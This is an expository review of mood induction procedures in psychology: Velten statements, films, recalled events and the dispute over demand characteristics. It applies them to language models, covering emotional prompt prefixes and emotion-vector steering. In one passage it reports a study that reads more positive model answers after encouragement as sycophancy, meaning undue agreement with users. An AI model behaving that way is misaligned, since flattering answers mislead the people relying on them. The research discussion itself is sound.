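# Human mood induction procedures as precedents for eliciting affect in language models through events

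## How psychologists change mood in the laboratory and check that it changed

Mood induction procedures are standard laboratory methods for temporarily changing how a person feels. Psychologists have used them since the 1960s to study how sadness, cheerfulness, anger or anxiety affects memory, judgement and behaviour. The procedures vary widely. In one, participants read sentences such as "I feel sad" and try to feel what they describe. In another, participants take a test and are told that they failed. Participants may rate their mood as worse after either procedure, but only those who read the sentences have been shown which answer would fit.

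Researchers have begun to try both kinds of procedure on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists have long had to ask whether a mood induction changed a person's mood or the person merely knew which mood to report. That question is harder to settle for models than it was for people, because a model can write sad sentences whenever someone asks for them.

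### Affect, mood and emotion

Many psychologists use *affect* as the umbrella term for moods and emotions. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, finds broad agreement that one defining feature of an affective state is its valence, meaning whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Many researchers add a second dimension, arousal, or degree of activation. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, while distress is unpleasant but as high in arousal as excitement.

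The distinction between mood and emotion is less settled. An emotion is commonly understood as a short reaction to something in particular, such as a tiger, whereas a mood lasts longer and has no obvious object. *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) treats a bad feeling as a mood until the person attributes it to a cause, at which point an emotional episode begins. By that standard, a woman who has just heard that she failed a test may be having an emotion, because she knows what upset her, although researchers still classify the procedure as mood induction.

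In *Inducing and Measuring Emotion and Affect*, Quigley, Lindquist and Barrett treat affect as the pleasantness and arousal of any mental state. They call the state an emotion when the person gives it an everyday name such as anger, shame or pride. If they are right, an experimenter who supplies that name may help create the emotion.

Psychologists induce moods so that they can separate the effects of a mood from those of other differences between people. Many researchers study whether sadness impairs memory by comparing depressed patients with healthy volunteers, but the two groups also differ in sleep, medication and life history, so researchers can't attribute a difference in memory to sadness alone. If the experimenter instead assigns people at random to a sad or a neutral induction, chance evens out the other differences. *Use of autobiographical stimuli as a mood manipulation procedure*,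 a 2022 review, describes induction as the most rigorous way to test what emotions cause. This reasoning depends on the assumption that a mood induced in the laboratory is equivalent to one that arises naturally, which is mostly what critics of particular procedures dispute.

### Which procedures name the emotion

Gerrards-Hesse, Spies and Hesse brought some order to the methods in 1994, after going through 250 studies. Hazlett (2012), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Standardized and Personally Relevant Stimuli*, sets out their five classes:

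- Free mental generation: the subject produces the mood under hypnosis or by imagining a situation.
- Guided mental generation: the subject reads self-statements, or watches a film or listens to music with the instruction to get into the mood.
- Emotion-inducing stimuli: the experimenter presents a film, a story, music or a gift and gives no such instruction.
- Need-related situations: the subject succeeds or fails at something, or has a staged encounter with another person.
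- Physiological states: the experimenter gives a drug or has the subject pose a facial expression.

The same film can fall into the second class or the third, depending only on whether the experimenter asks the viewer to enter the mood. That request matters a great deal if subjects might report what they think someone wants to hear. Two questions therefore sort the procedures that researchers have carried over to language models, or easily could, better than the five classes do: whether the subject encounters the name of the target emotion, and whether the event bears on the subject's own goals.

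| Procedure | What happens | Does the subject meet the emotion's name? | Does it bear on the subject's own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-statements | The subject reads first-person sentences that describe the mood | Yes, in the sentences or the instructions | No |
| Film or story | The subject follows events in other people's lives | Only if the instructions name it | No |
| Recalled event | The subject remembers and describes something from her own past | Usually, in the request for a sad or happy memory | Yes, but the event is over |
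| False feedback | The subject hears of a success or failure that the experimenter fixed in advance | No | Yes |
| Frustration task | The subject works at something that she cannot complete | No | Yes |
| Unfair offer or exclusion | Another player offers the subject a poor share of a sum, or other people leave her out | No | Yes |

The last three rows list event-based procedures, where something happens to the subject and nobody tells her how to feel about it. Unfair offers usually come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split.

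Self-statements are at the opposite end. The best-known set comes from Velten (1968), and Hazlett quotes one of the sentences, "I've doubted that I'm a worthwhile person". It contains no emotion word, but the intended mood is plain because participants are also told to get into the mood the sentence suggests. In *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019) also worry that the Velten procedure, and reading texts in general, may only prime subjects, bringing ideas connected with an emotion to mind without eliciting the emotion. Researchers have disputed for decades whether Velten's subjects change their mood or merely comply.

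*Experimental Research on Schema Modes*, a 2026 methods paper on the momentary states that schema therapists treat, makes a similar division. It separates guided procedures, in which the experimenter prescribes the state and the participant recalls or imagines a way into it, from experimental triggers that activate the state. The paper classes recall as a guided procedure, but the recalled event really happened and mattered to the participant, so the table places recall in between.

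Many theories of emotion hold that a person first registers that an event matters to her, and the feeling follows. Hazlett tested a weak form of this idea with 78 undergraduates, comparing standard pictures and short written scenes with personally relevant ones. The relevant material changed mood more, but the differences were small, and the study induced only positive and neutral moods. Responses to the personally relevant positive scenes also correlated with social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light, while responses to the other procedures did not. Participants may therefore still give the answers they think are wanted when a procedure is personal. Personal procedures also carry an ethical risk, since recalled events and staged situations can bring up real traumas. This is one reason so many laboratories prefer films.

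### Three ways of checking

A manipulation check measures whether the induction changed affect. Most often, the experimenter asks participants how they feel. In *What is in the feedback?*, a 2015 study of mood and learning, participants chose a happy, neutral or sad memory at least a week old, closed their eyes and relived it for two stretches of 30 seconds, answering questions about it in between. They then marked their happiness, pleasantness and sadness on 10-centimetre lines. They believed the exercise was about vivid remembering. This cover story hid the purpose of the procedure but could hardly hide the intended mood, since each participant had just chosen a memory for being happy, neutral or sad.

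The second kind of check measures behaviour. After inducing a mood, the experimenter gives a task with an objective score, such as a series of risky choices, to see whether performance shifts. The third records bodily reactions such as facial movements, heart rate or the skin's electrical conductance. These bodily measures do not settle what the questionnaire leaves open. Quigley and colleagues find no strong empirical case for treating any single objective measure, or any profile of measures, as the mark of a particular emotion. For example, people do not always scowl when they are angry or have a slower heart rate when they are sad.

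Self-ratings are vulnerable to what Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called demand characteristics, which are all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to the subject, from campus rumours to the procedure itself. A subject who picks up these cues tends to act in ways that support the hypothesis, largely without being aware of it. The mood check can itself be a cue, since, as Orne pointed out, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the result should change. This applies to event-based procedures too. A woman who has just failed a rigged test may not see the word "sad" until she reaches the rating form, but the form can still suggest the hypothesis to her.

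Filling in a self-report form can also change the mood it is meant to measure. Quigley and colleagues warn that rating one's feelings against a list of emotion adjectives may turn a vague unpleasant feeling into a definite emotion, and that any rating may weaken the feeling. They suggest using scales that measure only valence and arousal when the aim is to change affect in general.

Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues note that self-ratings show stronger effects of induction than cognitive, behavioural or physiological measures do. This may be because self-report is the most sensitive measure, since only the participant has access to the feeling, or because compliance inflates self-report the most. The size of the gap is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

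### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size, usually written *d*: the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. Take an invented experiment in which people rate how pleasant they feel from 0 to 100. Controls average 62. People who went through a sad induction average 41, and the standard deviation in each group is 16. Then

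*d* = (62 − 41) / 16 ≈ 1.3

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen induced person feels worse than a randomly chosen control about 82% of the time. This is because the gap between two such people averages 21 points, with a standard deviation of 16 × √2, or about 22.6. That percentage would be 50% if the induction had no effect, and about 64% with a *d* of 0.5. Some analyses report Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples and is interpreted the same way.

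*Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) used a common scale of this kind to compare 250 effects from eleven procedures, and found that films and stories had the strongest effects. A *d* of 1.3 on a self-rating can mean that people felt worse, or that they worked out that they ought to say so. *d* also depends on the spread of the ratings as well as the size of the shift. If the standard deviation in the example were 4, the same 21-point shift would give a *d* above 5. Human ratings rarely vary so little, but a language model can easily give nearly the same rating on every run, and a huge *d* may then reflect a shift of only a few points.

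### Language models, emotion vectors and steering

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a chat, the text consists of alternating turns from a user and the model. The model works from the transcript so far, up to a maximum length called the context window. For a model that handles only text, an event is therefore a piece of that transcript, such as a test result, an error message, or an offer from another player. An experimenter can start the same conversation a hundred times, with and without the event, which a psychologist can't do with a person.

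*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains why emotion might enter a language model during pretraining, the first of two training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing. Representing what people in a text are feeling helps it predict what they write, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a character, the helpful Assistant. They cannot specify the Assistant's behaviour for every situation, so where they haven't, the model relies on what it learned about people.

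As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to one emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted such vectors from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each story with a character who experiences that emotion. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text.

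One way researchers use an emotion vector is to measure how far the activations at a given token point in its direction. This reading does not depend on emotion words. When a user claimed to have taken Tylenol and to feel great, the "terrified" reading in the later layers was higher for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, although only one digit of the message had changed. Readings at the end of the user's message tended to reflect the user's emotion. Readings at the last token before the Assistant's answer predicted the emotional tone of that answer much better than the earlier readings did (a correlation of 0.87, against 0.59).

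The second use is steering, in which the researcher adds the vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. In the 1994 classification, steering is most similar to drugs, since it acts directly on the activations without any sentence or event. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These vectors influence what the model says it prefers, but Sofroniew and colleagues note that the experiment does not show that the model feels anything.

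They also did not find an emotional state of the Assistant held in persistent neural activity. The vectors mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current phrase, and the model can recover what came before by attending to earlier tokens. If a model has anything like a mood that outlasts its cause, the transcript probably carries it, because the failed test stays in the context window until the experimenter deletes it.

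## The Velten procedure and the dispute over compliance

The self-statement procedure that the psychologist Emmett Velten published in 1968 requires only a list of sentences. It became the most widely used mood induction, although subjects rehearse the expected answer as many as 60 times before rating their mood.

### Sixty graded sentences

Velten (1968), in *A laboratory task for induction of mood states*, tested an idea from cognitive therapy. *Gradual positive and negative affect induction*, a later paper on putting feelings into words, explains that the therapy he had in mind makes patients aware of how their verbal interpretations of events influence their feelings. If verbal interpretations have this influence, giving people new words should change how they feel.

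Velten's participants read 60 sentences aloud. The elation and depression lists both began with "Today is neither better nor worse than any other day", which a person in an ordinary mood can agree with, and each later sentence was only a little more emotional than the one before. The elation list went on to sentences such as "Things look good, things look great!" and finished with "God, I feel great!" The depression list finished with "I want to go to sleep and never wake up". A third group read neutral statements, for example that Utah is the Beehive State.

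Walsh's thesis, held by the Australian National University, prints a later set of instructions, in Velten's style, for getting into the mood. Subjects had 30 seconds for each card. Besides reading the sentence, they had to go over it in their heads, determined to believe it, or picture a scene in which they would have felt that way. They were to resist the impulse to reject a sentence that contradicted their own opinion, and any urge to laugh. The instructions also revealed the purpose of the exercise, to see "whether a person can talk themselves into a mood".

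After the reading, Velten measured seven outcomes, including self-reported mood, writing speed, decision time and how often people spoke spontaneously during the tests (summarised in Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019, *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*). The elation group reported a better mood than the others, wrote more words per minute and spoke more. The groups did not differ on a test of perceptual ambiguity. The writing speeds matter for the later dispute over compliance because none of the sentences participants read mentions how fast a happy person writes.

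Researchers have since changed most details of the procedure. In *Phenomenological Characteristics of Autobiographical Memories*, groups of 20 to 34 people read the 60 depressing statements from a screen at about ten seconds each. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues note that as few as 12 statements have been enough. *Toward a multiple method view of mood induction* added a period in which the mood could develop undisturbed, and reported mood changes lasting up to 35 minutes, even with other tasks in between.

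The content of the sentences caused a different difficulty, because some of Velten's statements describe the body or mind of a depressed person, such as "I'm so tired". If people read such sentences and then do badly on a memory test, the sad mood may have impaired their memory, or they may have taken the sentences as a suggestion that they were too tired to try. A shorter, 25-item list from 1991 left out every reference to impaired thinking because such references could themselves affect performance on the task that follows. It also left out suicide and bodily states, and it used the language of college students at the time. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues dropped "I'm tired of trying" from their own list for a similar reason.

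Both the happy and the sad version of the 25-item list led to poorer recall than a neutral control. This looks like good evidence against faking, since few people would guess that happiness makes them forget, but the poorer recall may come from thinking about oneself rather than from mood. Neutral statements in the Velten tradition are usually facts about the world, while the happy and sad ones are about the reader, and Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues point out that thinking about oneself may make the mind wander whatever one's mood. To address this, they wrote 20 neutral statements about the reader, such as "I buy groceries just like everyone else".

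Not all the sentences work as intended, either. When Jennings and colleagues had undergraduates rate 84 statements one at a time, only 52 fell in the intended part of the ranking. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues did better with a revised set of 80, which 106 people rated on a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). The sad statements averaged 3.15, the happy ones 6.84 and the neutral facts 5.74. These ratings can't show that anyone's mood changed, though, because a person asked how happy she felt while reading "I feel worthless" could answer from the meaning of the sentence alone.

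### People who do not respond

Clark (1983), in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, found that 30% to 50% of subjects fail to respond to the Velten procedure. Walsh cites a similar figure from a 1982 experiment by Sutherland, Newman and Rachman, in which 32% of subjects did not reach a mood change of 10%.

Group averages easily hide people whose mood does not change. If 40 people out of 100 do not change and the other 60 drop by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average drop is 12 points, and the experimenter reports a successful induction. *Trajectories of the Effects of Sad Mood Induction Procedures (MIPs)*, a thesis on how long induced sadness lasts, describes the usual alternative, which is to set a minimum change for each person, say 20 millimetres on a rating line, and exclude everyone who falls short. This is sensible if people rate their mood honestly. If some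 only report the mood they think the experimenter wants, the rule keeps them and excludes people who truthfully reported no change.

The Velten procedure leaves a third of people unmoved, which makes it a poor instrument, and Clark preferred sad music, to which almost all subjects respond. The failures also count against the compliance explanation. If subjects were only complying, one might expect fewer failures, since every subject could read what the sentences were about. A defender of that explanation can answer that people differ in how obliging they are.

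Clark also denied that the procedure supports the theory that prompted it. The fact that depressing sentences can depress people is evidence for the cognitive theory only if the sentences themselves cause the low mood, and nobody knew what strategies the subjects used. Walsh's instructions, for instance, invited them to imagine scenes from their own lives. Someone who becomes sad by remembering a funeral, with a card saying "I have too many bad things in my life" in front of her, has in effect gone through a different induction.

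### The case that subjects comply

By 1980 psychologists had a detailed version of the complaint about demand characteristics. Orne had opened his 1962 paper on them with a 1908 quotation about the "cheerful willingness" of subjects to assist the investigator. Polivy and Doyle (1980) and Buchwald, Strack and Coyne (1981), both of which Walsh discusses, argued that the content of the Velten statements and the instructions together let subjects predict the mood they were supposed to be in afterwards, and that subjects would probably go along with it.

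Researchers can test this with simulators, people who receive no real induction but are asked to act as if they were in the mood. If simulators match the scores of people who read the statements in earnest, compliance alone could have produced those scores, but it is a poor explanation for any measure on which simulators fall short. People simulated the effects of the statements quite well. Both the 1980 and the 1981 study concluded that the demand explanation could not be rejected, although Polivy and Doyle also found that it did not account for the whole reported shift. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues count Velten's own experiment among the tests of demand and call the results of such tests mixed.

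Buchwald and colleagues had remarked that saying something to oneself is different from believing it. Walsh tested whether the believability of Velten's statements matters. If the statements work by changing what people think about themselves, believable ones should work better. If they only signal a mood, believability should make no difference, because an absurdly gloomy sentence signals gloom as clearly as a plausible one. Walsh had 62 students rate the statements for believability, then took the 20 most and the 20 least believable from each of the two emotional lists. Another 85 students were divided into five groups. Four groups each read one of these sets of 20, and the fifth read neutral statements.

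The believable and unbelievable sentences were about equally effective at changing mood. Scores on a vigour scale worsened by 5.9 points among those who read believable depressing statements and by 5.7 among those who read unbelievable ones, while both elation groups improved slightly. Walsh found no differences between the groups on three tests of motor speed, including writing numbers backwards from 100. As Walsh says, the result fits the demand explanation.

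Three limitations weaken the evidence from Walsh's experiment. With 17 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The neutral group happened to start far more depressed than the others (15.6 on a scale where the other groups averaged between 5 and 6), which makes most comparisons with it unreliable. Walsh also sorted the sentences by what other students had found believable, so a statement classed as unbelievable may have been quite believable to the person who read it.

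### What defenders of the procedure replied

In the demand explanation, cues affect the results only if subjects doubt what the experimenter tells them, look for the study's real purpose, infer it correctly and then want to confirm the hypothesis. In 1986 defenders of the Velten procedure examined assumptions like these and found little evidence for many of them. Their argument is stronger for experiments with a good cover story than for Velten's. Walsh's subjects did not have to infer the purpose, because the experimenter read it aloud to them before they began.

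A second reply is that simulators who can act sad on request will not necessarily act sad when nobody has asked them to. This argument, which Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues repeat, is sound, since the simulator design shows that compliance could produce the scores but not that it did. But the Velten instructions come close to asking subjects to act, because subjects must try to experience a feeling, suppress their objections and refrain from laughing.

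Defenders have also relied on measures that are hard to fake. Clark concluded that the procedure reproduces the effects of mild natural depression on a wide range of variables, some of which subjects probably cannot fake. The evidence from such measures is uneven. Walsh reports that writing speed distinguished people who had read depressing statements from controls when researchers compared each person with her own earlier speed, as Natale did in 1977 and 1978, but not when they compared one group with another. Rogers and Craighead (1982) found no relation between the valence of the statements and physiological arousal. Writing speed can also be easier to fake than it looks, because many people would guess that a depressed person writes slowly and could slow down without being told to.

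The most direct reply was Finegan and Seligman's *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure* (1995). As in a drug trial, they used placebo groups, who read Velten's neutral sentences but were instructed to feel a positive or a negative mood. If the instruction produced the effect, the two groups should have reported different moods. However, they did not differ from each other or from people who read the neutral sentences without such an instruction. Only Velten's positive and negative sentences produced differences in depression, anxiety and hostility. After a second study ruled out two alternative explanations, Finegan and Seligman concluded that the procedure's effects on mood are genuine.

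Their design rules out one version of the demand explanation, that people will report any mood an experimenter names. It does not rule out the version that Polivy, Doyle and Buchwald's group had in mind, in which the statements themselves are the cue. Subjects can infer the expected answer much more easily from sixty sentences about failure and exhaustion than from a single instruction. Those sentences also make a gloomy report seem reasonable, whereas ten minutes of reading facts about Utah does not. The neutral list can't work as a placebo pill does, because subjects can tell it from the depressing list.

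### Closing one's eyes instead

The instruction alone had no effect on Finegan and Seligman's subjects, but it had a large effect in other laboratories. A 1991 experiment with 15 people per condition compared Velten statements, music, both together, and a bare instruction to get into an anxious or sad mood. All four changed mood, with no reliable differences between them. Groups that small can't show that two procedures are equal, so Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues ran a larger test online in 2019, using the statements that had received the strongest ratings in their earlier survey.

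They assigned 445 people at random to seven groups. Everyone first read an instruction to get into a happy, sad or neutral mood, and then watched a four-minute film clip. For the happy groups it was the song "Hakuna Matata" from *The Lion King*, for the sad groups the death of Mufasa from the same film, and for the neutral groups a documentary about magnets. Four minutes of matching music followed. During the music, some participants read 15 Velten statements while others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. Before and after, all of them rated adjectives such as "sad", "lonely" and "cheerful" from 0 to 4. The changes in the mood that each procedure targeted look like this:

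| Target mood | During the music | Average before | Average after | Change (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Read sad statements | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.81 |
| Sadness | Closed their eyes | 0.76 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Joviality | Read happy statements | 1.54 | 2.21 | 0.70 |
| Joviality | Closed their eyes | 1.42 | 2.00 | 0.68 |

Compared with the neutral groups, the happy procedures raised joviality with a *g* of 1.35 and the sad ones raised sadness with a *g* of 1.28. The statements had no detectable additional effect. Closing one's eyes seemed slightly better for inducing sadness, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

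This result may mean that the request to be sad produces the sadness, or the report of it, and that the statements merely repeat the request. But all participants had also seen the film and heard the music, which may have produced most of the sadness before the first statement appeared. The comparison also can't distinguish compliance from real change, because both groups knew the target mood and tried to reach it, and people may well be able to make themselves sad without reading the statements.

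That last possibility would also explain why the placebo subjects of 1995 reported no change in mood. They had to read neutral sentences while trying to feel bad, and the reading probably interfered with the remembering and imagining that people can do with their eyes closed. If so, the instruction to feel bad works when people are free to follow it, and a depressing list helps mainly by giving them something to imagine. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both results better than the idea that subjects simply report the mood they were told to feel.

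Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues tried to measure response bias with a social desirability scale, which identifies people who claim, for example, that they always eat healthily. Participants with high scores reported more joviality and less sadness before the induction, but the scores did not account for the effects of the procedures. This suggests that the effects did not come from a wish to look good, but it is weaker evidence against compliance, because a participant in the sad groups who wanted to help the experimenter would report sadness rather than hide it. The researchers also asked for honest answers and told participants not to worry if they did not feel the mood at once, but the same message mentioned that the procedure had worked well on a lot of people.

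Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, found a cleverer way to hold the cues constant, using pictures with matching music or sounds instead of statements. Half of the participants just looked at the pictures, and the other half had to appraise each one actively. Both halves saw the same happy or sad material, so they had the same information about which mood to report. If the mood ratings came only from that information, the gap between the happy and sad groups should have been the same in both halves, but it was significantly smaller among those who had appraised the pictures. Moulds and colleagues conclude that self-reports are not entirely a product of response bias.

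The word "entirely" is important, because the design can detect a genuine component but can't measure its size. The design also assumes that active appraisal doesn't change the cues. Participants busy judging pictures may have less attention left for working out what the experimenter wants, in which case compliance would also shrink. Software that scored participants' facial expressions could have helped, but it detected no effect of the induction. Moulds and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust facial expressions as a measure and keep using self-reports, but a sceptic could equally take it as a failure to confirm the self-reports.

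Moulds and colleagues also list other controls that psychologists have tried: deceiving participants about the purpose of the study, adding "as if" groups, and telling people to expect the opposite of the intended effect. Inductions had weaker effects in studies with such controls, which suggests that compliance accounts for part of the effect usually reported. The most defensible view is that the Velten procedure changes the mood of many people, that compliance enlarges the effect on self-ratings by an unknown amount, and that the individual sentences matter less than Velten supposed.

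### Emotional sentences in prompts

The language model studies that most resemble Velten's procedure add a short emotional sentence to a prompt and look for changes in the answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed first-person sentences of five to eight words before questions from six benchmarks covering school mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mixture of harder reasoning problems. The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Before a question about saving money for a holiday, the sad version was "I feel like crying over this mess." They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

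The emotional sentences mostly had very little effect on accuracy. On the mathematics problems, where Zhao and colleagues also tested a fourth model, GPT-OSS, the largest loss was 1.8 percentage points (GPT-OSS with an angry sentence, from 94.7% to 92.9%) and the largest gain was under half a point (DeepSeek with a sad one). Paraphrasing the question as well lowered accuracy by as much as 7.8 points, so the models were far more sensitive to the wording of the problem than to the emotion in the sentence before it. Only the questions about social situations gave clearly more variable results, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

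One part of this study is particularly close to Velten's graded list. On the medical questions, Zhao and colleagues used the sentences "I am sad", "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad", and did the same for the other five emotions. Stronger wording made only a small and inconsistent difference. Prefixes written by four graduate students gave much the same results as the machine-written ones. Only a small program, trained in advance to choose an emotion to suit each question, helped fairly reliably. The gains were modest, and they suggest that different wording helps with different questions rather than that a particular mood helps a model think.

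Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, examined the tone of answers as well as their accuracy. They wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity at various intensities, had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more, and added them to questions for the same model. Accuracy again barely changed. The largest shift came from human-written encouragement, which raised accuracy from 91% to 93%, while anger lowered it by about 0.1%.

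The tone shifted much more. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare its answers with and without the emotional addition and pick the more positive one. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Feedback on mathematical solutions scored 0.73 with model-written encouragement, and feedback on arguments scored 0.22 with model-written insecurity. Patel and colleagues interpret high scores as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with the user. But human-written encouragement scored 0.48 on the same mathematical task, so it is doubtful that encouragement itself raised the score. Patel and colleagues report no significance tests, and a single model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and graded the answers.

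Together, the two studies found a larger effect on how answers sound than on whether they are right. Neither study tests a mood induction in Velten's sense, in which the subject reads "I feel worthless" as a sentence about herself. In a chat, "I am extremely sad" comes from the user, and a good assistant should understand that the user is sad but need not be in any emotional state itself. Zhao and colleagues meant it this way and deliberately avoided assigning emotions to the model. The prefixes were also a single sentence long, whereas Velten used sixty sentences, so their small effects are weak evidence about what a full list would do.

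### Why a model is the extreme case

If an experimenter gave a language model Velten's 60 depressing statements, told it to take them as its own, and asked it to rate its mood from 0 to 10, it would very probably give a low number. In the writing that models learn from, a speaker who says she wants to go to sleep and never wake up does not usually go on to rate her mood highly. That pattern is enough to produce a low rating, whether or not anything in the model resembles a mood.

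With people, the demand explanation depended on subjects looking for the purpose of the study and wanting to confirm it, and defenders of the procedure could reply that there was little evidence of either. That reply fails for language models, because what would be compliance in a person is how a model normally works, and it requires neither suspicion nor a wish to please the experimenter. The cues are part of the input from which the model computes its answer. Pretraining has made it continue texts consistently, and post-training has made it follow instructions, including an instruction to try to feel what a sentence expresses.

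Measures that are hard for people to fake lose much of their value with language models. A person simulating sadness may fail on these measures because she doesn't know how sadness affects the behaviour or can't control it. A model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who really were sad, so even effects too subtle for a student to fake may be quite easy for it to reproduce. It may shorten its sentences, expect the worst and judge others harshly without being asked to, because those things go together in the texts it learned from.

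Looking inside the model does not immediately help. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors come from stories about emotional characters, so a sentence such as "I feel worthless" should raise the reading for sadness just because it describes a sad speaker. A high reading just before the answer could also reflect the gloomy reply the model is about to write. To separate these possibilities, researchers can adapt placebo and simulator groups to models, but the controls have to be stricter than those psychologists used with people.

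The distinction between playing a sad character and being in a sad state may make little sense for a language model if its every answer comes from a character it has learned to play. Even then, a state worth calling affect should influence something the Velten sentences don't already describe, such as a choice between two unrelated tasks. A mood rating can't provide that evidence, because the sentences already contain the answer. Telling the model that it failed a test keeps the reaction out of the prompt, though the model may still copy the reaction from the many accounts of failure in its training data.

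## Films, stories and recalled events

Velten's sentences describe a mood, whereas a film, a story or a memory presents an event, and the subject's mood is a reaction to it. In a film or story the event happens to somebody else, while in autobiographical recall it happened to the subject. Researchers had tried such procedures on language models by 2023. Stories are easy to put into a prompt, but a story about a frightening event also contains much of the information a model needs to fill in a questionnaire about fear.

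### Showing people a film

In a typical film experiment, participants watch something neutral, such as a nature documentary, an uneventful scene from a popular film or a screensaver of moving coloured shapes, and rate how they feel. They then watch a clip chosen to elicit a particular emotion and rate their feelings again. Researchers have put together standard sets of clips, so different laboratories can use the same scenes.

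Viewers can recognize a sad scene without being told it is sad, because they can follow what the characters stand to lose. But the actors' faces and the music also show which emotion the director intended, so a viewer who feels nothing can still work out which rating the researchers expect. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues point out that demand characteristics in experiments using film depend greatly on how specific the instructions are.

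Their 2019 meta-analysis combined 45 studies with 6,675 participants, about two thirds of them women. Each study used negative, positive and neutral clips, and the effect sizes compare ratings after an emotional clip with ratings after a neutral one. The table leaves out the minus signs, which reflect only how the data were coded.

| Rating | Type of clip | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
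|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Negative | 1.69 | 1.45 to 1.93 |
| Valence | Positive | 1.22 | 1.04 to 1.41 |
| Arousal | Negative | 1.77 | 1.24 to 2.30 |
| Arousal | Positive | 1.34 | 0.91 to 1.78 |

The abstract gives 1.49 for negative valence, but the results section reports that figure as the average over all effects. A *g* of 1.69 means someone who has just watched a negative clip will report feeling worse than someone who has watched a neutral one about 88% of the time. Positive clips may have a smaller effect because the neutral ones are already rather pleasant. A nature documentary, for example, relaxes people, which leaves less room for their mood to improve.

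These figures include any effect of compliance, because the meta-analysis covered only self-ratings. In about three quarters of the studies, every participant watched all the clips. A participant who sees a documentary, a comedy and a funeral in one session can tell which one the researchers expect to be rated lowest.

There is also weak evidence against compliance. University students tend to respond to demand characteristics more than other people, so if compliance produced much of the effect, student samples should show larger effects. They did not, for either negative or positive clips. However, the estimate for negative clips is so imprecise that the true difference could be as large as 0.7 in either direction.

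Chance accounts for very little of the variation between the studies. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues tried to explain the rest with four regressions, with a total of 58 coefficients for factors such as the participants' age, the number of clips and whether the clips had sound. Three were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The meta-analysis is good evidence that films change self-ratings, but it gives little guidance on what makes one film experiment work better than another.

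### Asking people to remember

In autobiographical recall, the experimenter asks the participant to remember an event with a certain emotional charge as vividly as she can, and to re-experience what she sensed and felt at the time. Participants describe the event aloud or in writing. Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, explain that experimenters often give a cue, usually a word but sometimes a song, a smell or a picture. A cue works faster if it contains more of the memory.

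Outside the laboratory, too, people become sad by remembering things, which is a reason to think that the induced state resembles an ordinary one.

The evidence on recall is much thinner than on films. Fernández-Pérez and colleagues screened 820 articles and reviewed 27 studies, only nine of which had data suitable for the meta-analysis. Many of the experiments they describe were small. Benau and Atchley (2020) had 31 people listen twice to a piece by Prokofiev at half speed while thinking of a sad memory, which they then wrote down. Sadness rose (*d* = 1.25) and happiness fell by about as much, though some of the effect may have come from the music. Sadness had returned to its starting level by the end of the session.

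In a 2014 experiment by Allen and colleagues, 24 people recalled a negative or a neutral event and described it aloud for one minute. The two kinds of memory led to different ratings of anger, guilt and anxiety as well as sadness. Experimenters have little control over which emotions a memory evokes, because they can ask for a negative memory but can't choose what happened in it.

Recalling happy memories does not always improve people's mood. Cady and colleagues (2008) asked 124 young adults to choose the song with the strongest happy memory from each of five periods of their lives, and to write about each memory. Average positive affect was 2.74 out of 5 before the session and 2.78 afterwards. If people simply reported the mood a task suggested, writing about five happy memories should have raised the ratings more. But nobody had asked these participants to get into a mood, and an explicit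 request might have produced more compliance.

Jallais and Gilet (2010) found that recall changed mood more than music or guided imagery did. Fernández-Pérez and colleagues attribute this larger effect to brain activity, since remembering an emotional event activates regions similar to those active during the event. But the comparison can't show that the personal event caused the larger effect, because asking for a sad memory reveals the intended mood at least as clearly as playing sad music does.

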